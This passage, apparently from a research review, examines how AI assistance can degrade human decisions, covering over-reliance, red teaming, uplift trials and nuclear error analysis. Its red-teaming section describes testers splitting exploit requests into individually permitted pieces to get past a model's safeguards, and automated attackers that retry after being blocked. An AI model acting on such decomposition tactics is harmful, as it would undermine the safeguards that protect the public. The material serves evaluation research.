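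This is degradation, measured with random assignment and an unaided baseline. But the AI was almost always wrong, so the experiments measure the damage bad advice can do but not the benefit of good advice. Nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same degree when the AI is usually right. The stakes were also tiny, and a doctor deciding whether to refer a patient may be more careful than someone who could lose 10 cents.

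If the effect carries over, AI assistance is dangerous when neither the person nor the AI knows the answer, holding back is the best choice, and the interface shows a fluent answer anyway. An evaluator who tests only questions that force a choice, or leaves out cases with no clear answer, would miss these situations.

### Less checking and less effort

Checking an AI's answers takes work, and that work uncovers fewer errors as the AI improves. A reviewer finds an error about once in every ten careful checks if the AI is wrong in one case out of ten, but only about once in every hundred if it is wrong in one case out of a hundred. The operations researcher Gérard Cachon argues in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that employees respond by checking less, and that paying them enough to stay careful becomes more expensive. Wharton Human AI Research's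 *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls the result a "human-AI contracting paradox", because a firm may have reason to prefer a less reliable AI that keeps its staff alert.

In the break-even formula, the loss *L* from each wrong answer may grow as the error rate *e* falls. If halving the error rate also doubles the loss, the damage *eL* stays the same. This is an economic argument and has little direct evidence behind it. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gave every radiologist the same opening run of correct suggestions. To isolate the effect of that run, researchers would have to vary how many correct suggestions people see before the first error.

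The form of the advice can also discourage checking. In the data from Shi and colleagues, pre-filled answers led raters to make mistakes, and raters who saw several candidates often missed the right one when it wasn't the model's top choice.

Harm can also appear after the help has ended. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials with 1,222 participants. Some participants solved problems with GPT-5, which had the solutions and would give them if asked. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. The table compares the participants who had used GPT-5 with those who never had it.

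| Trial | Solved alone: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

In the fraction trials, participants with the AI solved more problems and skipped fewer than those without it. Their performance dropped only after the AI was removed.

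The first trial exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could pass without knowing any arithmetic. This rule and an attention check together removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it. The second trial screened everyone with a pretest taken without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

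In that trial, participants who had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the problems when they later worked alone, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The two groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but they chose how to use the AI, so some other difference between them may explain the result.

Liu and colleagues did not tie payment to right answers. They also tested people only minutes after removing the AI, following a session of about 15 minutes, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI also reduced how much students retained from mathematics problems, which suggests that some of the harm may outlast a single session.

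These after-effects appear when people no longer have assistance, so they are not degradation, but they can distort tests for it. If months of AI use have weakened the skills of a hospital's staff, the staff will score poorly when the AI is switched off for a test, and the AI will look more helpful than it would in a comparison with staff who had never used it.

The situation to test during AI assistance is a rare error after a long run of correct advice, particularly where checking the advice takes about as long as doing the task. The situations to test after assistance ends are outages and hard cases that the AI hands over to someone who has come to rely on it.

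### Ignoring good advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone whose only mistake is to give the AI too little weight will not make worse decisions with it, judged by the evidence available at the time. They move towards the right conclusion but stop too early. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI's new evidence should raise it to 60%. If she gives that evidence a quarter of its proper weight, she arrives at about 28%. If she treats only patients above 50%, she doesn't treat this one, just as she wouldn't have without the AI. If she gave the evidence enough weight to change her decision, she would treat the patient, which is also what she would do if she gave it full weight.

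People who under-use AI advice therefore gain less from it than they could, but under-use alone doesn't make their decisions worse than they would be without help. In chatbot data analysed by Kong and colleagues, for example, workers answered questions alone, then saw an AI's response and could revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, though they gave the AI about a quarter of the weight they should have. Workers who had GPT-4o scored 85%, while GPT-4o alone scored 88%. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that followed it 92% of the time would have scored 2.6 points higher.

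The same kind of rule scored 1.4 points lower than the workers who had a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. These workers could read the model's reasoning and judge when to ignore it, so some of their distrust was justified.

People who give AI advice too little weight can still decide worse with it if they also make another mistake. The radiologists underweighted the AI overall, but double counting made some of their decisions worse. They also took about 4% longer with the AI, which could matter in a busy department even if no single reading got worse.

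Encouraging people to trust an AI more can make it harmful where it wasn't before. In the model by Kong and colleagues, suppose that a person already knows 90% of the AI's evidence but ignores the overlap. If they give the AI half weight, it makes their decisions worse only when its capability is below 60% of theirs. At full weight, that threshold rises to 80%. If distrust is the cause, the largest shortfalls should occur where a strong AI advises someone confident in their own opinion. An evaluator looking for degradation should give those contexts low priority, but should check them again after any campaign to increase trust.

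### Remedies and where they fail

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, broadly divides remedies for over-reliance into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that tell them more about the AI's reasons or certainty.

In studies, explanations have done little to help people spot an AI's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, but participants overrode wrong answers 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reviews research in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

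Explanations seem to help when they make the AI's answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A worked solution to a maze can meet that condition, but a paragraph of medical reasoning may not. According to other work described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, an explanation can also help by showing where the AI's reasoning differs from the person's own. This addresses double counting more directly because it separates what the AI adds from what the person already knew.

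Showing people the AI's confidence does not reliably protect them either. The radiologists saw a numerical probability for each abnormality, and their decisions got worse in the cases where it showed that the AI was uncertain. People also cannot tell from a confidence display when the AI is confident but wrong. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that people rely more on systems that express confidence.

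In its review of earlier work, *AI Watchdog* reports that asking people to decide before they see the advice works more reliably than giving them explanations, at least for single decisions. But it also describes a study in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three interventions of this general kind, meant to interrupt automatic acceptance, all failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. The physicians in the dermatology experiment also answered first, and still gave up some correct answers when the AI contradicted them. Deciding first makes people do some of their own thinking, but it does not stop them from counting the same evidence again when the AI repeats it.

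Delaying the AI's advice might give people time to form their own opinion without having to record a first answer. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) had 17 people identify targets from a simulated drone. When the AI was wrong, people were right 50.2% of the time if its advice came instantly and 61.1% if it came late. But the fast AI was also less accurate, so the delay may not explain the difference. Nobody worked without AI, so the study can't show whether either kind of advice was worse than none.

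Another approach is to change what the AI contributes. In a discussion published by Wharton Human AI Research, Alex Moehring, a researcher on the radiology study, argues that a slightly weaker AI could help people more if it used information they lack. A developer who picks the model that scores best when tested without a human would reject that AI.

The most drastic remedy is to stop combining human and AI judgements. In an editorial announced by RSNA (2025), a radiology society, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol call for AI systems and radiologists to have clearly separate roles. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best policy for dividing the cases in their data, using the AI's own estimate to assign each one. It gave most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. They could calculate this because they had measured all three arrangements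 on the same kinds of cases.

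## What do red teaming and uplift studies find, and what do they miss?

Before releasing a general-purpose model, AI developers have people and programs attack it (red teaming), and they sometimes run experiments on how much it helps people with a task (uplift studies). Neither kind of test was designed to find situations in which a model makes its users decide worse. But a search for those situations needs both the red teamers' experience of hunting for rare failures and the uplift studies' comparison of people who have the AI with people who do not.

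### How a red-teaming exercise runs

A red-teaming exercise needs a target, an attacker, a goal and a rule for deciding whether the attacker succeeded. Developers describe these exercises in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Several exercises appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards.

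In one red-teaming exercise, testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help them exploit publicly known software flaws. They sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible successes. In one of these, the model had only found and repaired a flaw, which Anthropic allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into requests that were each permitted, without showing the model the target or the overall aim. Six of those ten sessions produced no working attack, and the other four produced one only with the help of a second, weaker model.

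Automated attackers work the same way but make more attempts. In Anthropic's exercise, a language model without the usual safeguards takes the role of a human red teamer. It can query the target up to 400 times, is told when a request has been blocked, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A program then checks whether the attack succeeded.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two further kinds of automated test. The first uses a fixed set of hostile prompts written by attacker models. Half come from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training, to check that the model had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks. The second uses attackers that read each reply and adjust their approach over several turns. OpenAI scores this test by the worst case of *n* attempts, so the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any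 of them. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the model would withstand a single attempt 99% of the time but all of 100 attempts only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The score therefore measures what a persistent attacker can obtain, which may be very different from what an ordinary user sees.

Automation makes it easy to repeat an attack thousands of times, but someone still has to decide which results matter. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support human judgement instead of replacing it, partly because red teamers have no standard definition of success. It also compares the push for automation with the history of content moderation. The Trajectory Labs testers achieved their partial successes through much manual trial and error.

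When no program can check the result, developers ask experts to judge it. Anthropic had specialists in biology and chemistry develop dangerous scenarios with the model and rate its "uplift" from 0 to 4. A 0 meant the model offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 meant its insights were comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. These ratings are opinions about how much the model helped, whereas an uplift study compares people who used the model with people who worked without it.

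### What counts as a success

Most of these tests evaluate the model's output. Anthropic reports a "harmless response rate", the share of harmful requests for which the model's response did not facilitate the requested harm. Across 16 policy areas and seven languages, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% without a system prompt (the standing instructions an application gives a model) and 99.53% in Anthropic's chat application. OpenAI similarly checks whether a model's responses and actions break the company's safety policies.

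Red teaming and uplift studies can both miss a misleading answer to an innocent question. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who sent a chatbot very similar accounts of the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither person had asked for anything harmful, and the second answer looks like ordinary advice for a headache, but someone who followed it might not reach hospital in time.

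Developers also test factual accuracy. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so its net score barely changed. The score doesn't measure whether readers would catch the extra wrong answers or believe them. The film-detail experiments described earlier suggest that this matters, because people who saw an AI's answers almost stopped admitting that they did not know.

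Red teamers sometimes notice such effects without measuring them. In Anthropic's biology exercises, the model offered optimistic plans, made errors of scale and supplied figures that turned out to be guesses. It revised its plans readily when challenged. According to the system card, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while those who did not tended to carry them forward. A confident but faulty plan, given to a user without the knowledge to question it, is a context in the sense used here. But the card does not give the number of errors that each kind of user accepted, and nobody attempted the same work without the model. A novice who follows a faulty plan is also a reassuring result in a test for weapons risk, although the same behaviour would be a serious problem in a hospital laboratory.

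In another of Anthropic's exercises, five biologists each worked with the model and an expert in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against an invented disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, mostly because they spotted technical details that the others missed, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. No team tried it without the model, so the exercise cannot show whether they were right.

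### The case for including people

Some researchers argue that adversarial testing should cover the person as well as the model. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks from 2021 to 2025. They filtered the papers by keyword, compared the abstracts with descriptions of six human-related topics, and checked the closest matches by hand. Only nine papers engaged seriously with any of those topics. The automated filtering may have missed some, but even ten times as many would be under 1% of the list.

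According to Fan and colleagues, people can make an attack less or more damaging than a test of the model alone would suggest. A driver who feels the car accelerate towards a stop sign may brake, so an attack that fools the model is "only halfway successful". But a driver who trusts the car after many uneventful journeys may not be watching.

They illustrate the importance of timing with a simple model. A person does *n* tasks in a row and follows the AI until it visibly fails, then works alone. An attacker can corrupt the AI's answer once. Write *e*<sub>H</sub> for the person's own error rate and *e*<sub>M</sub> for the AI's, and suppose that the attack always causes an error. The expected share of wrong decisions is then

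attack on the first task: (1 + (*n* − 1)*e*<sub>H</sub>) / *n*

attack on the last task: (1 + (*n* − 1)*e*<sub>M</sub>) / *n*

In the simulations, the person is wrong 10% of the time and the AI 20%. Over ten tasks, 19% of decisions are wrong if the attack comes first and 28% if it comes last. The error rate is higher with a late attack because the person spends the first nine tasks following an AI that is less accurate than they are.

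The result reverses if the AI is more accurate than the person. With the error rates swapped, an early attack leads to 28% wrong decisions and a late one to 19%, because the early failure makes the person rely less on the more accurate AI. An evaluator who looked only at the task on which the AI failed would miss most of this harm. An ordinary AI mistake could have the same effect.

However, these results follow from assumptions about how people behave, because Fan and colleagues ran simulations without human participants. They also treat recovery inconsistently, since the simulated person can regain trust between two attacks but never after a single early attack. If trust returned quickly, the timing of a single attack would matter much less.

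*Organization Matters* (2025), based on interviews with practitioners, found that red teams had yet to collaborate meaningfully with users, although one interviewee's team had invited hostile users to take part in testing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red teams should examine both the product and the setting in which people will use it, including an organisation's incentives and procedures.

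### The case for testing the model alone

One advantage of tests without users is that developers can repeat them exactly. OpenAI reruns attacks that worked on earlier models to check that they no longer work, and can compare versions on identical prompts. For instance, the success rate at resisting instructions hidden in web pages and other outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79% between two of its models. To repeat a trial with users on the same cases, researchers would need new participants for every version.

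Tests of the model alone are also fast. 10a Labs, an Anthropic contractor, ran more than 6,700 prompts on Fable 5.1 before its release. By contrast, Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, after developers had released much stronger models.

Some outputs, such as a working cyberattack written on request, are dangerous no matter who receives them, so testers do not need to observe users to identify the danger. For this kind of failure, a test that thousands of automated attackers can repeat is better than a trial with a few hundred people.

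The argument is weaker for ordinary advice, where a test without real users is useful only if it predicts how well people do with the model. Bean and colleagues checked this for medical questions. They took 236 questions from a standard medical benchmark, chosen to cover the same conditions as the scenarios in their trial, and compared each model's score on a topic with the results of people who had used that model. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the benchmark while its users scored below 20%. Simulated users scored higher than real people, and their results predicted little about which scenarios real people would find difficult.

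### How an uplift study works

Researchers running an uplift study usually assign people at random to have access to an AI or not, and report the average effect:

average effect = average outcome with access − average outcome without access

A negative effect on the quality of decisions is degradation, averaged over all the contexts in the study.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists ways the comparison with a control group can fail: participants in the control group may use AI without permission, the two groups may exchange information, or a developer may update the model halfway through. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, adds that search engines increasingly include AI-generated answers, so a control group with internet access may no longer be free of AI. If both groups use AI, the difference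 between them shrinks, which makes both harmful and beneficial effects harder to detect.

### Medical advice for the public

The trial by Bean and colleagues is the clearest published example of an uplift study in which people performed worse with AI assistance. They randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth could use any source they would normally turn to at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

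Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as if they were happening to the reader. For each scenario, participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Each group gave 600 responses.

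When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time.

People with a chatbot also did worse than the control group on one of the two outcomes, naming a relevant condition. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If about a third of the assisted responses named one, then about 47% of the control group's did. People with a chatbot therefore understood their situation less well, but their decisions about what level of care to seek did not differ significantly from the control group's.

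The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with users, compared with 94.9% when they were given the whole scenario. One reason is that users left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user began with only part of the relevant information, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those 16.

Participants lost more correct answers when choosing among the models' suggestions. The models proposed an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were right, hardly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the information they could get from the model.

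The study's participants were not ill, so they may have taken less care than people with real symptoms. The AI groups had to use an assigned chatbot, while the control group chose familiar sources, so some of the difference between the groups may come from using an unfamiliar tool. The models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues are unsure whether higher benchmark scores will mean better results for users.

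### Software developers and the missing control group

A second trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), measured time instead of accuracy. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied 16 programmers working on large software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Because every programmer worked under both conditions, differences in skill between programmers could not explain the result.

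The researchers estimated the effect as

average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden − 1

The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would cut the time by almost 40%.

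This slowdown is not degradation as defined here, because taking longer is not the same as deciding worse. But the trial shows why being free to ignore an AI does not protect people from it. The programmers could have done every task without the AI. They mostly used it because they thought it was helping, and using it did not correct that belief. An organisation that asks its staff whether an AI improves their work could be misled in the same way.

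METR's later work shows how hard it has become to repeat such a comparison. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second study, begun in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. This time, it estimated that AI made the ten returning programmers 18% faster and the 47 new recruits 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning programmers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new recruits.

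METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it, and one completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. The pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged people too. As a result, the study lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

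The same problem could affect a search for degradation, because as people come to depend on an AI, fewer will agree to work without it, and those who do may be unusual. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and experiments with fixed tasks. Surveys are easier to run but have no control group. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents gave a median estimate of 1.4 to 2 times for the increase in the value of their work, depending on the question, and 3 times for the increase in their speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the programmers who had misjudged their own speed.

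### Studies of misuse

Many uplift studies test whether AI would help someone do harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an eight-week trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five practical tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet or current language models from three leading developers. To keep participants from getting help from others, the researchers blocked email and messaging and let them read online forums but not post.

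The researchers also gave all participants four hours of training in using language models and switched off some of the models' safety filters. These choices make sense for estimating how far a determined novice could get, but they make the trial less informative about ordinary users, who have had no such training.

The purpose of a misuse study also affects which results researchers follow up. If an AI misleads a novice attempting something dangerous, the developer can count that as evidence of low risk, whereas researchers studying medical or engineering work would treat it as a failure to be investigated. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares misuse studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Their results range from no significant uplift to a fourfold improvement in novices' accuracy, and several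 had 30 participants or fewer. A study that small could find no significant effect even if the AI moderately improved or worsened performance overall, or helped some participants and hindered others.

### What an average can hide

An average gain can hide a loss in some contexts, and a trial may be too small to reveal it. If assistance lowers accuracy by 20 points in a context that makes up 5% of cases, the average falls by only one point. In a trial with 600 responses per group and about 40% of them correct, as in the one by Bean and colleagues, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 5.5 points if the responses are independent, which is too wide to detect a one-point change. Analyzing that context separately would not help much, because it would contain only about 30 responses per group and the margin of error would grow to about 25 points, more than the 20-point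 loss. For each of the trial's ten medical scenarios, with 60 responses per group, the margin is about 17.5 points.

The trials may also leave out the situations that matter most. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions with easily described symptoms, and they note that results might differ for rare diseases or unusual symptoms. Becker and colleagues let programmers bring their own tasks, which made the work realistic but left the mix of situations to chance. Neither trial set out to include the situations that the research on double counting and reduced checking suggests are risky, such as a rare error after a long run of good advice.

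*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends deciding in advance which subgroups to compare, for example by skill, experience with AI or type of task, and recruiting enough people to detect differences between them. It also proposes a stricter threshold for new claims, *p* < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This would reduce false alarms. A researcher who tests 20 subgroups at the usual threshold can expect about one to look significant even if the AI has no effect in any of them. But according to the guidelines, some research teams will struggle to follow these recommendations, and models change faster than researchers can run trials.

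*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tried out its protocol on volunteers and concluded that uplift studies should describe in detail how an AI changes the way people work, rather than aim for statistical power. It argues that regulators and designers seldom need a single yes-or-no answer.

The two approaches suit different stages of finding where AI assistance makes decisions worse. Watching a few people work can reveal how an answer misleads them, as it did in the 30 medical transcripts, but showing that they would have done better without the AI takes a controlled comparison. Researchers can concentrate that comparison on the suspicious situation instead of spreading participants over every kind of case.

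So far, researchers have mostly had to look for harmful contexts after a study is finished. Bean and colleagues found harm on average, so they did not need to search for a harmed subgroup. The best evidence that an average can hide harm still comes from Povyakalo and colleagues, who re-analysed an existing trial and found that the most able mammogram readers appeared to do worse with computer assistance.

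Red teamers deliberately search for failures but seldom measure how these affect a user's decision. Uplift researchers can measure this effect, but they usually test only the situations that happen to be in their sample.

| | Red teaming a model | Uplift study |
|---|---|---|
| What testers vary | Prompts, attack strategies and safeguards | Whether people have access to the AI |
| Who is in the loop | A human or automated attacker, rarely an ordinary user | Participants doing the task |
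| What counts as failure | Output or actions that break the developer's rules or achieve the attacker's goal | Worse results than the control group or, in misuse studies, much better ones |
| Is there an unaided control? | No | Yes, though usually with internet access |

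## How do nuclear analysts search for situations that lead operators into error?

Nuclear risk analysts take an accident that operators know how to handle, work out how it could unfold differently, and pick out the versions in which a competent crew would probably do the wrong thing. Red teamers and uplift researchers seldom do this. In the 1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sponsored the development of one detailed procedure for doing so, ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis). The NRC's *ATHEANA User's Guide* (2007) contains a simplified version.

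### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the flow of water that normally carries away its heat, and it shut down automatically. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it but then stuck open. For more than two hours, the operators did not realise that cooling water was escaping through the valve, and the core suffered severe damage.

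The NRC's *Representations of Selected Operational Events from an ATHEANA Perspective* explains how a trained crew missed the leak. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve was shut, but it showed only the position the control system had ordered. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, a sign of the leak, but the operators discounted the heat because the valve had leaked before.

The water level in the pressurizer also misled the operators. The pressurizer is a tank where a cushion of steam above the water lets operators control the pressure. A small reactor leak normally makes the level in this tank fall, but this leak was through the tank's own relief valve, and the level rose. The operators had learned in the US Navy's nuclear programme to dread "going solid", which means filling the tank completely and losing control of the pressure. The plant's procedures also set a maximum level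 of 400 inches. With the gauge at 363 inches and rising, the operators cut the emergency flow of cooling water almost to nothing, less than five minutes after the accident began. Later they dismissed very high temperature readings from the core as instrument faults.

More careful operators with the same training and instruments might well have done the same. In 1991, a crew at Crystal River in Florida faced a similar situation. A valve that lowers the pressure stuck partly open while its indicator lights showed it closed. The crew settled on a wrong explanation for the falling pressure and, for six minutes, bypassed the system that would have injected cooling water automatically. The briefing at the start of their shift had mentioned trouble with that indicator.

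### Why analysts look for situations

Early methods of human reliability analysis, from the 1970s and 1980s, focused on "human error". The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, noted in *NUREG-1624, Revision 1, Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines* (1999) that this phrase carries a "connotation of blame". The committee welcomed ATHEANA as the first major attempt to model the circumstances that lead crews into unsafe actions.

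The method rests on the NRC's observation that when highly trained staff with detailed procedures make a disastrous mistake, the plant is usually behaving in a way they do not expect or understand, the instruments are misleading, or the written procedures do not fit what is happening. The staff have seldom just skipped a step or overlooked a gauge. Replacing them leaves those conditions in place, so their successors could make the same mistake.

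This observation comes from reviews of accidents and near-accidents, which cannot show how often crews cope with equally strange situations. It is a reason to look for such situations, but it does not show how dangerous any one of them is.

Analysts also needed a better way to handle errors of commission, in which people take a wrong action. Most risk models covered only omissions, such as failing to start a pump, whereas the crew at Three Mile Island did harm by cutting a flow of cooling water that had started automatically. In *Application of a new technique for human event analysis (ATHEANA)*, Forester describes the need to cover both kinds of error as a major impetus for the work. An analyst can list omissions by reading through the required actions, but the possible wrong actions are countless, so the analyst has to identify those that would seem right to a crew at the time.

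The NRC uses the term *error-forcing context* for a situation that makes an unsafe action more likely. It combines the state of the plant with *performance-shaping factors* such as training, workload and the quality of the instruments. An error-forcing context does not necessarily involve degradation in the sense used here. Nuclear analysts estimate how likely a crew is to err in a given situation, but do not normally ask whether the crew would have done better without a particular instrument.

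### What analysts do before the search

ATHEANA has nine steps. In the first two, the analysts agree on the question and decide which accidents and actions to include. They then describe the accident, define the error, examine what could influence the crew, search for deviations, consider whether the crew could recover, estimate probabilities and add the results to the plant's overall risk model.

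The NRC illustrates the search with an accident in which a valve that releases steam into the air sticks open after a reactor shuts down, which may cool the reactor dangerously fast. The control room has 30 minutes to stop the release. To do so, it has to send someone to the roof of the turbine building to close a second valve by hand, using a long rod that passes through a concrete barrier.

The analysts start by describing the *nominal scenario*, the course of events that they and the operators expect. They write down which equipment fails and when, how the main readings change, and what the operators would see. They also record their assumptions, which are usually that equipment fails completely and at once, that the instruments work, and that all crews respond alike. In the valve example, they also assume that the weather is good and that the crew thinks ahead. The later search can change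 each of these assumptions.

Next they define the *unsafe action*, which in this case is failing to close the second valve within 30 minutes. Analysts sometimes need to split one failure into several. For example, operators can cool a reactor in an emergency by pumping water in and letting it escape through a valve. They might never start this process, or they might stop it too soon. Different situations would lead to these two errors, so an analyst who treated them as one could miss the situation that causes the second. Even the way an operator turns off a pump can matter. A pump switched to "off" may restart automatically when the plant needs it, but if the operator locks the switch, someone has to unlock it first.

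The analysts then go through 16 performance-shaping factors. Six mainly concern the people: their training and experience, habits and informal rules, teamwork, staffing levels, communication, and physical fitness for the task. Four concern the work: its procedures, its complexity, the time available, and workload and stress. Five concern the equipment and surroundings: the instruments, the design of the controls, the working environment, access to the equipment, and any special tools. The last is distraction, for instance from irrelevant alarms or from events that differ from those in training.

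Few of these factors are good or bad in every situation. A crew that works slowly through its procedures may make fewer mistakes but can run out of time in a fast-moving accident. An informal rule to ignore a gauge that often sticks is useful, but it misleads operators when the gauge is right. The NRC therefore wants analysts to consider the factors together and to record any that are harmless in the nominal scenario but could become a weakness if events went differently.

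Much of this information comes from interviewing operators and trainers and from watching crews in a simulator. The simulator matters because people do not always know how they or their colleagues would act. The NRC used a shortened form of ATHEANA to study pressurized thermal shock, the danger that a sudden drop in temperature could crack a reactor vessel under pressure. In one simulated accident, a methodical crew reached the relevant step in its procedures only after the danger had arisen, although some members had noticed the conditions fairly early. In several exercises, crews' responses surprised even the plant's trainers.

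### The search for deviations

In the central step, analysts search for *deviation scenarios*, plausible departures from the nominal scenario that could mislead or delay the crew. They generate these with *guide words*, a technique borrowed from the chemical industry's hazard and operability studies (HAZOP). They apply each word to an expected event and ask what would happen if the event occurred differently.

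| Guide word | A question it could prompt |
|---|---|
| No or not | What if the automatic injection of cooling water did not start? |
| More | What if the leak were larger than expected? |
| Less | What if the one working pump delivered less water than it should? |
| Early, late or never | What if the pumps started normally but failed later, when their room overheated? |
| Quicker or slower | What if the pressure fell more slowly? |
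| Shorter or longer | What if the batteries ran down sooner? |
| Part of | What if the valve stuck half open? |
| As well as | What if unrelated equipment also failed and set off alarms? |
| Reversed | What if the stuck valve closed by itself? |
| Repeated | What if the relief valve opened a second time? |

The analysts apply the words both to the event that starts the accident and to everything that follows. The words overlap, so the analysts are less likely to miss something important. But applying all ten groups of words to every event would produce a long list of mostly harmless variations, so the analysts concentrate on the weaknesses they have already found. For example, if a procedure has operators check a reading only once, the word "slower" leads the analysts to consider a version of the accident in which the reading becomes abnormal only after the crew has passed that step.

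Guide words help analysts think of ways events could differ, but they don't show whether a difference would confuse operators. To help analysts judge that, the NRC lists 14 features that make situations hard to understand or manage, drawn from research by David Woods, Emilie Roth, Randall Mumaw and their colleagues. The table below shows six of them, with examples from Three Mile Island added in the last column.

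| Feature | What happens | At Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| Garden path | Early evidence points strongly to a simple but wrong explanation | The rising level suggested too much water |
| Changing situation | People have acted on one explanation and find it hard to revise | The crew kept the flow low despite signs of a leak |
| Missing information | A key reading is unavailable | Tags on the panel hid the indicators for closed backup water valves |
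| Misleading information | A reading gives a false picture | The light indicated that the relief valve was shut |
| Masking | Something else seems to explain the evidence | The valve's earlier leaks seemed to explain the hot pipe |
| Impasse | The procedures or the crew's understanding no longer fit the situation | The leak procedures gave no direct guidance for this kind of leak |

The list also includes choices in which every option has a drawback, and problems that multiply faster than the crew can deal with them. Recognising these features in a past accident is much easier than predicting which of them will combine in the next one.

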